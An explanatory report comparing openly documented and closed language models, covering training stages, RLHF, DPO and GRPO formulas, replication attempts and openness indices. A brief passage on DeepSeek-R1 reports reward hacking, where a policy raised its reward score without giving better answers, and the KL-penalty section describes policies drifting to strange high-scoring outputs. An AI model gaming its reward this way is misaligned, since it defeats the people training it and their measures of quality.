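# How openly documented language models compare with closed systems: architecture, training pipeline, performance and scrutiny

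## What are the stages of building a chatbot, and what can be published at each?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are both built around a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and adjust them over a series of training stages until the network gives useful replies. Along the way they accumulate text, code, settings, records of the training runs and saved copies of the weights, and they can publish or withhold each of these separately.

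OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights and training data of their chatbots' models private. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, let anyone download the finished weights but don't publish most of what went into making them. A smaller group, largely research institutes and community projects, publishes nearly everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models.

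To show what can be published, this section follows Olmo 3 Think, a model whose makers withheld very little. It has 32 billion weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It belongs to the Olmo 3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, released in November 2025.

### From web pages to a base model

Building a chatbot begins with collecting text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, which yielded 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or repetitive, and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies cut this to 9.7 billion. The team then added academic PDFs, program code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia, though web pages still made up about three quarters of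 the final mix.

A developer can publish the text itself, a list of its sources, or the filtering code, which shows how pages were selected. Ai2's researchers, for example, trained a small classifier to score web pages for quality, and its examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT. A page could therefore score well partly because it resembled a ChatGPT conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), warns that automated filters sometimes remove legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English, which a list of sources would not show.

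The next stage is tokenization, in which a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. A language model works on these tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. A developer can publish the tokenizer too. Ai2 reused its previous model's tokenizer, which derives from one that OpenAI had made public, although OpenAI keeps its main models closed.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model reads a stretch of text, estimates how likely each possible next token is, and then receives the real one. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the real token would have seemed a little more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In the notation of van Duijn and colleagues, training tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

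L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context the model is given, Θ is the model's weights, and P is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct token is the one that already appears at position i.

The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. Two shorter phases followed, each using 100 billion tokens, one rich in mathematics, code and question-answering and the other in long documents. The three phases took about 47 days in total, mostly on 1,024 graphics processors. The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but cannot yet follow instructions reliably.

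Besides the weights of the base model, a developer can publish the training code, the settings (such as the size of each adjustment), the logs that record how the prediction error fell, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Checkpoints let researchers study how an ability develops. Ai2 released five small base models with intermediate checkpoints for this purpose on 30 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Olmicro*. Checkpoints also let people change a model partway through its training. Ai2 argues in its *Olmo 3* announcement that many worthwhile changes, such as adding specialist knowledge, have to be made at earlier stages of the pipeline, and a person who has only the finished weights cannot return to those stages.

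### From base model to chatbot

Post-training is everything done to a base model to make it a usable assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 used examples that include long passages of worked reasoning, many of them synthetic, meaning produced by software rather than a person. Developers can publish the examples and, if people wrote or judged the answers, the guidelines that told them what a good answer looks like.

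After that, the model trains on feedback about its own answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models compare answers, and their recorded comparisons form the preference data. A separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Ai2 instead used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference data without a separate reward model. Ai2 then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, for example, checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs code that the model wrote.

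Feedback data has been hard to obtain. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) surveyed 15 projects presented as open alternatives to ChatGPT and found that at most half provided it. At least among the more open developers, recent releases have shared more. NVIDIA published the reward model from its RLHF stage (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026), and the Swiss AI project released a preference dataset (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

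Post-training took Ai2 about nine days, bringing the total to roughly 56. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per processor-hour. That figure excludes the research that produced the recipe, most of which the team did on smaller models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the data, labour and computing power for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Either amount is beyond most university departments, so publishing a recipe lets many people inspect a training run, but few can repeat it.

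Developers test the model throughout the process on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Ai2 assembled 43 tasks to guide its work on the base model and set four further benchmarks aside until after release, so that it could not tune the model to them even by accident. Evaluation code is worth publishing because scores depend on details such as the wording of the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which correcting the prompt format raised scores more than the reinforcement learning under study did. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can also distort scores. Ai2 released the tool it uses to look for such overlaps.

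Finally, the developer deploys the model as part of a larger system, the chatbot. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The operator of a chatbot also normally writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Someone who downloads a set of weights gets only the model, which may behave quite differently from the same model on a company's website.

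The table sets out the publishable items by stage, with examples from the releases above.

| Stage | What a developer can publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Source list, raw and filtered text, filtering code | Olmo 3: training text and deduplication code |
| Tokenization | Tokenizer | OpenAI's tokenizer, the basis of Olmo 3's |
| Pretraining | Training code, settings, logs, checkpoints, base-model weights | Olmo 3: all of these |
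| Instruction tuning | Example prompts and answers, annotator guidelines, training code | Olmo 3: instruction data and code |
| Feedback training | Preference data, annotator guidelines, reward model, answer-checking programs | Apertus 1.5: preference data; Nemotron 3 Ultra: reward model |
| Evaluation | Test questions, evaluation code, contamination checks | Olmo 3: evaluation code and overlap search |
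| Release and deployment | Final weights, licence, system prompt, content filters | Apertus 1.5: final weights under the Apache 2.0 licence |

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

People can use a *closed model* only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. Claude is a current example. Users see the model's inputs and outputs, and the developer can change or withdraw it at any time.

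An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, while the developer largely withholds the training data and training code. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is one example. The weights come with a licence, which can set conditions on their use. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the Olmo models, says that DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, but companies that want to run Kimi K3 as a service for others need a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million. Lambert does not count licences with such conditions as open source, and adds that many of their terms have never come before a court.

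The developer of a *fully open model* releases the weights, the training data or the means to rebuild it, the training code, and documentation. Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, is one example. Its developers offer every training dataset for download, along with the training and evaluation code and a checkpoint from each post-training stage, but users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before they can get the final weights.

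The phrase "open source" is less dependable than these three terms because its meaning has shifted. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported that in AI it typically meant making a model's architecture and weights public. Lambert reserves it for releases that also include the training data and code. Kimi K3 would plausibly count as open source under the older usage but does not under Lambert's.

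Many releases fall between the definitions. Lambert's main example is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, for which the company publishes much but not all of the training data. In its white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promised to release the weights, the software, the recipes and all the data it has the right to redistribute, though elsewhere the paper says only "most of the training data". The planned data release was over 10 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA went on to pretrain the largest model in the family, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on 20 trillion. These figures don't show that half the data is public, because a training run can use the same text several times and the release covers more than one model. When only part of the data is public, an outsider can sometimes show that a document was in the training data but can never rule it out.

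### The withdrawal of Codex

Research that relies on a closed model can become hard to reproduce when the company withdraws the model. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support that Thursday for Codex, a model for writing program code. The company had offered a free trial version since 2021, and many academics had built experiments on it. Liesenfeld and colleagues wrote that the three days' notice undercut the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers.

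That number is rough. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an essay from the week of the announcement, counted 96 computer-science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract and called this a likely undercount, because it missed work published elsewhere or still in draft. Liesenfeld and colleagues mention a search that returned more than 150 preprints and over 800 entries on Google Scholar. Not every paper that mentions a model depends on it, so the true number could be higher or lower, though it is not small.

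OpenAI advised users to move to GPT-3.5, which the essay notes was worse than Codex in some settings. Switching may be only a nuisance for an application, but it does not help researchers reproduce a scientific result. Small changes in a model can have large effects on its output, so if a second team repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a different answer, it cannot tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

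The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that, after widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that researchers would keep their access to Codex. The papers therefore did not immediately become unrepeatable. But researchers had to apply, OpenAI decided whom to admit, and access would last only for a limited, unspecified period.

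This problem would not have arisen if the weights had been downloadable, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people already hold. Seger and colleagues count this among the dangers of releasing weights, but it is also what makes released weights attractive to anyone trying to repeat an experiment. An open-weight model would have served these researchers as well as a fully open one, so the Codex case is a good argument for publishing weights but has little to do with publishing data.

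Researchers also need the training data to interpret experiments on a model. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning experiments on open-weight models in which rewards unrelated to the correct answer worked as well as real ones. They attribute this to contamination, since the undisclosed training data can contain the test questions, in which case the reward taught the model hardly anything new. Weights alone offer only indirect evidence of contamination. Ai2 therefore released a further set of models for such experiments, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, after removing overlaps between their reinforcement-learning data and the text from the earlier stages.

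## How does training on human feedback work, and what would an outsider need to repeat it?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's version of RLHF. The company used it to turn GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that does what its users ask. Most later methods are easiest to understand as changes to the three steps in that paper.

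### The three steps of InstructGPT

The first step was instruction tuning. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because people who used the original GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these examples to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

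Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The whole set therefore held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties.

These comparisons trained a reward model with 6 billion weights, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

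loss(θ) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w; θ) − r(x, y_l; θ) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, r is the score, and θ is the reward model's weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and E is an average over the comparisons that gives each prompt the same total weight. If the two answers score the same, the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so OpenAI could shift all the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

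Preference data is noisy. OpenAI's trained contractors agreed with each other on which answer was better about 73% of the time. A second team using the same prompts and guidelines would therefore collect somewhat different data and train a somewhat different reward model.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers about 31,000 further prompts, all from customers, and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody labels anything at this stage. The quantity that training tries to raise is:

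objective(φ) = E[ r(x, y; θ) − β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_φ(z) ]

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, written π, and φ is its weights. The policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability π_φ(y | x), and the instruction-tuned starting model gives the same answer with probability π_SFT(y | x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts towards answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward. In the final term, z is ordinary pretraining text and γ is the term's coefficient. OpenAI added this term because without it the model got worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and translation.

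Training includes a divergence penalty because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and its scores are reliable only for answers like those the contractors ranked. Without the penalty, training can push the policy toward strange answers that score well but that nobody would want.

The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT to those from the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

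### Why an unpublished setting matters

Suppose training could end at either of two policies. Policy A earns an average reward of 2.0 with a divergence of 5 from the starting model. Policy B earns 2.2 with a divergence of 12. Without the pretraining term, the objective is the reward minus β times the divergence.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.0 | A |
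| β = 0.02 | 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.90 | 2.2 − 0.24 = 1.96 | B |

The two policies tie at a β of about 0.029. An outsider who had the same prompts, reward model and code but didn't know β could therefore end up with a different chatbot.

Real projects use values above and below that threshold. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 and report that 0 and 2 both gave poor results, with the best values around 0.01 to 0.02. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used 0.05 when they rebuilt an older OpenAI project. With that value, policy A would score higher in the example, 1.75 to 1.60.

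In Huang and colleagues' experiments, two of the smallest models drifted too far, ending with divergences of about 50 and 85. They scored higher on the training objective than the others, but GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the output ran whole sentences together without spaces.

InstructGPT's β is public, but only in an appendix. Other details in the appendices are also easy to miss. The main text describes instruction tuning for 16 passes over the examples, followed by reinforcement learning from the resulting model. But according to an appendix, the starting models for reinforcement learning had seen the examples only twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

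The guidelines for contractors are harder to reproduce because OpenAI changed them during the project. While collecting training data, it told contractors to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The paper excerpts the evaluation guidelines, so anyone who used them to collect new comparisons would train a reward model on different preferences from OpenAI's.

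### Training on preferences without a reward model

PPO is cumbersome because a training run has to hold the policy, the starting model, the reward model and usually a value model, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The policy also has to generate new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that removes most of these requirements.

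They start from a known result. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes reward minus β times divergence is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Finding Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

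r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Here θ stands for the chatbot's weights, so the preference data adjusts the chatbot directly. Suppose that training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. With β = 1, the quantity inside σ is log 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8 for the recorded choice. With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 0.53, so training keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Because β has this effect, the developer still has to publish its value for an outsider to repeat the training.

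An outsider needs the preference data, the starting checkpoint and the settings to repeat DPO training. DPO doesn't use a reward model, a value model or a separate set of reinforcement-learning prompts, so the developer has none to release. If the model that wrote the compared answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training a substitute on the preferred answers alone. This lets outsiders use other people's preference data, though the substitute only approximates the missing model.

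Someone repeating an RLHF run can't assume that replacing PPO with DPO will give the same result. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion weights. Huang and colleagues then trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons in the same order. The scores implied by DPO predicted held-out human choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. DPO's derivation shows that DPO and PPO-based RLHF share an ideal solution, but not that real training runs reach it.

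### Rewards that a program can check

RLVR can work without human judgements in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without instruction tuning. A checking program rewarded correct answers and working code, and gave a separate reward for placing the reasoning between the required markers. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

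DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. For each question q the policy writes a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, and each one receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, and std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

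The advantages enter this objective, which training raises:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

The ratio ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q) measures how much more likely answer i has become since the policy generated it. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε to limit how far one batch of answers can shift the policy. D_KL is the divergence from a reference model, as in RLHF, and DeepSeek set its weight, β, to just 0.001.

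This method does not need preference data, annotator guidelines or a reward model. For an outsider to repeat it, a developer would instead have to publish the questions, the correct answers and the checking program.

That saving applies only where answers can be checked. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in more stages. It first trained the base model on thousands of conversational examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. It used the model's best answers for another round of instruction tuning, on about 800,000 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

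DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers. Repeating R1 in full would require all of this data as well as the mathematics problems.

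### Attempts to rebuild a pipeline

Huang and colleagues set out to repeat OpenAI's RLHF results from a 2020 project that taught models to summarize Reddit posts. OpenAI had released the comparisons, its code and a trained model for that project. They avoided InstructGPT because answers to open-ended instructions are hard to judge and the models take a long time to train.

The replication of OpenAI's summarization work used Pythia, an open family of base models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and trained each size from four random seeds. The data consisted of 116,722 human-written summaries and 92,858 comparisons. As in OpenAI's work, larger models did better. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released model, but that model had only 1.3 billion weights, so the similar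 improvement with size is better evidence that the replication succeeded.

To reproduce OpenAI's work, Huang and colleagues had to document more than 20 implementation details, some of which look trivial. For example, programmers often use the same special token to mark the end of a text and to pad short examples to a standard length. Because training ignores padding, it then ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop writing. OpenAI's paper also mistakenly left a square root out of the formula for the reward model's initial weights. For a network 2,048 numbers wide, the two versions differ by a factor of about 45. Huang and colleagues could tell which was right because OpenAI's code was public.

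Even with code and data, researchers repeating OpenAI's summarisation training had to guess in places. OpenAI reported a million training episodes, far more than the available prompts, so they inferred that it had gone through the prompts repeatedly. They also used the released model's behaviour and older code to work out how OpenAI had probably scored summaries that never reached an end marker.

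Outsiders had less to work with for DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek held back its training data and code. In January 2025 the AI company Hugging Face started a public project, Open-R1, to rebuild them. Two months later, *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, cited seven other works as signs of similar trouble in reproducing DeepSeek's results and suggested that the R1 paper may have left out critical details.

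DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a downloadable base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. The DAPO team started from the same base model, which made DeepSeek's score a fair target. They scored 30 with ordinary GRPO, then added five changes one after another.

| Change | What it does | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Starting point | 30 |
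| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit, instead of penalizing them | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | Raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Applies a penalty that grows as an answer nears the length limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, so long answers count for more | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions that the model gets always right or always wrong | 50 |

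Clip-Higher shows how much a default setting can matter. With ε at the usual 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The policy therefore keeps reinforcing the tokens it already favors and stops sampling alternatives. Dynamic sampling, which deals with the zero-advantage groups described above, brought the largest gain, but the team measured it last, on top of the other changes, and it might have added less on its own. Each score is an average of 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the effect of random variation between attempts but not between training runs.

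The final system beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, and the team released its code and a dataset of 17,000 problems. But the team could not tell whether DeepSeek had used the same techniques, and it dropped the divergence penalty that DeepSeek's formula includes. DAPO therefore matched the quality of DeepSeek's result with a method that may be quite different.

DeepSeek published more detail in September 2025, six months after DAPO, in the journal version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The current text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the learning rate, batch size, answer lengths and clipping limit. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, the clipping limit, ε, was 10, fifty times the usual default. According to the paper, low values harm performance. If DeepSeek used a similar value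 in the run that scored 47, that could explain part of the gap the DAPO team faced, but neither paper settles this.

### Repeats from public data in 2026

Fully open models allow a more direct test. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (October 2026) compared several open model families in *OLMo-Detect* and found that only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 gave complete access to the data from every training stage, though they did not consider Apertus 1.5. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (October 2026) reported that they had rerun all three post-training stages of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model using Ai2's public data. They used 2.15 million examples for instruction tuning, 260,000 preference pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, on 32 graphics processors.

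This repeat is less complete than it first appears. The main text says each stage started from the previous stage's model, but an appendix lists Ai2's released checkpoints as the starting points for DPO and reinforcement learning, so any differences from Ai2's first stage did not carry over into the later ones. Zhang and colleagues also held back 1,000 examples from each stage because they wanted to test methods of detecting training data, not match Ai2's scores. Their work is good evidence that outsiders can run each stage from the public files, but weak evidence that running the whole chain would produce an equivalent chatbot.

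The result of one training stage can depend heavily on the stage before it. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a small model in different ways before on-policy distillation, a stage in which a larger model scores each token the small model writes. After a short round of instruction tuning, the small model's accuracy on mathematics and science tests peaked at 35.4%, against 33.6% without any preparation. After RLVR, it entered distillation at 38.5% but then fell to 28.4%. These experiments used one main pair of models, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. Still, to repeat a training pipeline, an outsider would need to know the order and length of the stages and which checkpoint was passed between them, not just which stages were used.

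### What a repeat requires

Repeating the training can mean an exact rerun, which should produce the same weights or as near to them as the hardware allows, or it can mean using any method to build a model that performs about as well. Outsiders cannot rerun InstructGPT's training exactly, because OpenAI has kept GPT-3's weights and the comparisons private, and the paper prints invented prompts instead of the real ones from OpenAI's customers.

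Even with full disclosure, an outsider might not reproduce identical weights. Huang and colleagues found that padding a text on the left instead of the right slightly changed a reward model's scores. The difference is negligible in a single score, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training examples, so a small early difference can change all its later examples. The evaluation may also be hard to repeat, because their otherwise open project used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and OpenAI could withdraw that model as it did Codex.

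| What is needed | For an exact rerun | For similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The same checkpoint, tokenizer and prompt format | A base model of comparable strength |
| Instruction data | The same examples in the same order | Public or newly written examples of the same kind |
| Preference data, if used | The recorded comparisons | New comparisons, with guidelines for the people or model judging them |
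| Source of reward, if used | The reward model's weights or the checking program | A reward model or checker that is accurate enough |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts, if used | The full list, with any correct answers | Enough prompts of suitable difficulty |
| Algorithm | The training code | A precise description and time to experiment |
| Settings | β, ε, learning rate, batch size, length limits, sampling temperature and number of steps | Sensible starting values and a budget for tuning |
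| Stages | Their order, their length and the checkpoint passed on | An order that works for the chosen model |
| Randomness | Seeds, software versions and type of hardware | Several runs, including the failures |
| Evaluation | The same questions, code and judge | The same questions, code and judge |

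## How do researchers measure how open a model is?

Developers may call a model open whether they publish only its weights or every stage of its training. To compare models, researchers list the items a developer could publish, check which ones are public, and combine the results into a score or a label. The main measures differ in which items they include and how much each one counts, so they can give different results for the same model.

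### Scoring a release feature by feature

In their 2023 survey of alternatives to ChatGPT, Liesenfeld and colleagues rated 13 features of each system as open, partial or closed. Five features covered availability: the source code, plus the data and weights of both the base model and the RLHF stage. Six covered documentation, including the licence and a data sheet (a structured account of how a dataset's makers collected and selected it). The other two covered access through an installable software package and through an API, which lets other programs use the model. The licence counted as open only if it was a true open-source licence covering the whole system.

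*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) expanded the list to 14 dimensions. It added the model card (a standard summary of a model's design, training and test results) and moved the licence into the access group. Each dimension scores 1 point if open, 0.5 if partially open and 0 if closed, and all 14 count equally.

| Group | Dimension | What counts as open |
|---|---|---|
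| Availability | Source code | All code for data processing and training |
| | Base-model data | All of it open to inspection |
| | Base-model weights | Weights shared and training procedure open to inspection |
| | Instruction-tuning data | All of it open to inspection, including data for later stages such as RLHF |
| | Final weights | Fully open to inspection |
| Documentation | Code | Documentation for every component |
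| | Architecture | Full account of the design and training setup |
| | Preprint | Archived and covering all parts of the system |
| | Paper | Peer-reviewed and covering all parts |
| | Model card | Comprehensive |
| | Data sheet | Comprehensive |
| Access | Package | Packaged release in a public software index |
| | API | Open to anyone without restrictions |
| | Licence | Open-source or "responsible AI" licence for the whole system |

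Anyone can propose a judgement if they link to evidence for it, and an expert reviews the proposal before publication. The evidence comes from the developers' own papers, code and web pages.

Because all the criteria count equally, a developer gets as much credit for a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper as for releasing all the training data. A developer that withholds all the data could in principle still score 12 out of 14, or 86%. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call their assessment of training data relatively superficial. They write that even the most open projects in their survey described their data instead of sharing it directly, often with little detail about how the text passed through the training pipeline.

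The same researchers launched a successor, the European Open Source AI Index, in February 2025. According to Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), it has 15 features in the same three groups. The index also covers models for images, code, video and audio. It assesses the base model's data separately from the data used to tune it because developers often publish the tuning data but keep the base model's data private (Blankvoort, 2026, *Assessing data transparency*).

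### How weights change a ranking

Suppose model A is open on 8 of the 14 dimensions and closed on the other 6, including both data dimensions. Model B is open on 6, including both data dimensions, partially open on 3 and closed on 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions count once | 8 / 14 = 57% | 7.5 / 14 = 54% |
| Each data dimension counts three times | 8 / 18 = 44% | 11.5 / 18 = 64% |

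Tripling the weight of the two data dimensions raises the maximum score from 14 to 18. Model B gains all 4 extra points and model A gains none. The two models tie when each data dimension counts 1.25 times as much as each of the others, so a small increase in the weight of the data dimensions erases A's lead.

Which set of weights is better depends on the purpose. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers might reasonably prefer A, while a researcher looking for test questions in the training data needs B. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest weighting the data dimensions more heavily when it matters exactly what a model was trained on. They also predict that companies will lobby to give the easiest features the most weight.

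Another way to decide how much each feature should count is to ask the people who use the models. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) describe MusGO, an index of music-generating models. The index's makers surveyed music-technology researchers about which features mattered to them, and open code, model weights and documentation were among the more essential. A survey makes the scoring less arbitrary, but it records what those researchers need, and an auditor or a court may need something else. Readers can also download the scores from the European Open Source AI Index instead of relying on its ranking.

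### Companies, models and components

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly project led by academics at Stanford and other American universities, scores companies on their transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its flagship model. Thirty-four questions cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested it, and 36 cover its use, including the number of users and protection for whistleblowers.

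This subject is much broader than openness. Only one of the 100 questions asks whether the company has released the weights, so a company with a closed model can score well by explaining what it does. Twenty questions concern training data, but most ask for facts about it, such as its size or its five largest sources. One asks whether any third party has direct access to the data, which a company could provide without making the data public. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies and left out research institutes such as Ai2, so it doesn't include the most fully documented models.

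Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the method changed. In 2023 the team gathered public information, and in 2024 it asked companies for reports. Those reports included information the companies had not disclosed before, which accounted for much of that year's rise in scores. In 2025 the team rewrote the questions and collected the information itself for six companies. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those six, so the index partly measures willingness to take part.

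Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched an Openness Index that scores individual models. Under its *Openness Index Methodology*, assessors give 0 to 3 points for each of six components: access to the weights, the weights' licence, access to the training data, the data's licence, disclosure of the training method, and release of the training code. They score pretraining and post-training data separately and average the two scores, then convert the total out of 18 to a scale of 0 to 100.

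A closed model with an ordinary API and no other disclosure gets 2 points, or 11 out of 100. Weights that anyone can download and use without meaningful limits are worth 6 points, or 33 out of 100. Data accounts for a third of the total, compared with a seventh in the 14-dimension score. A developer that describes its data sources but shares none of the data can score at most 72. The highest score at launch was Olmo's 89 (16 points).

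Six components can't capture much detail. Checkpoints, for instance, have no component of their own. When a developer updates a model, the assessors count only what the developer discloses about the new version, so the score can fall even if the developer hasn't withdrawn any earlier disclosures.

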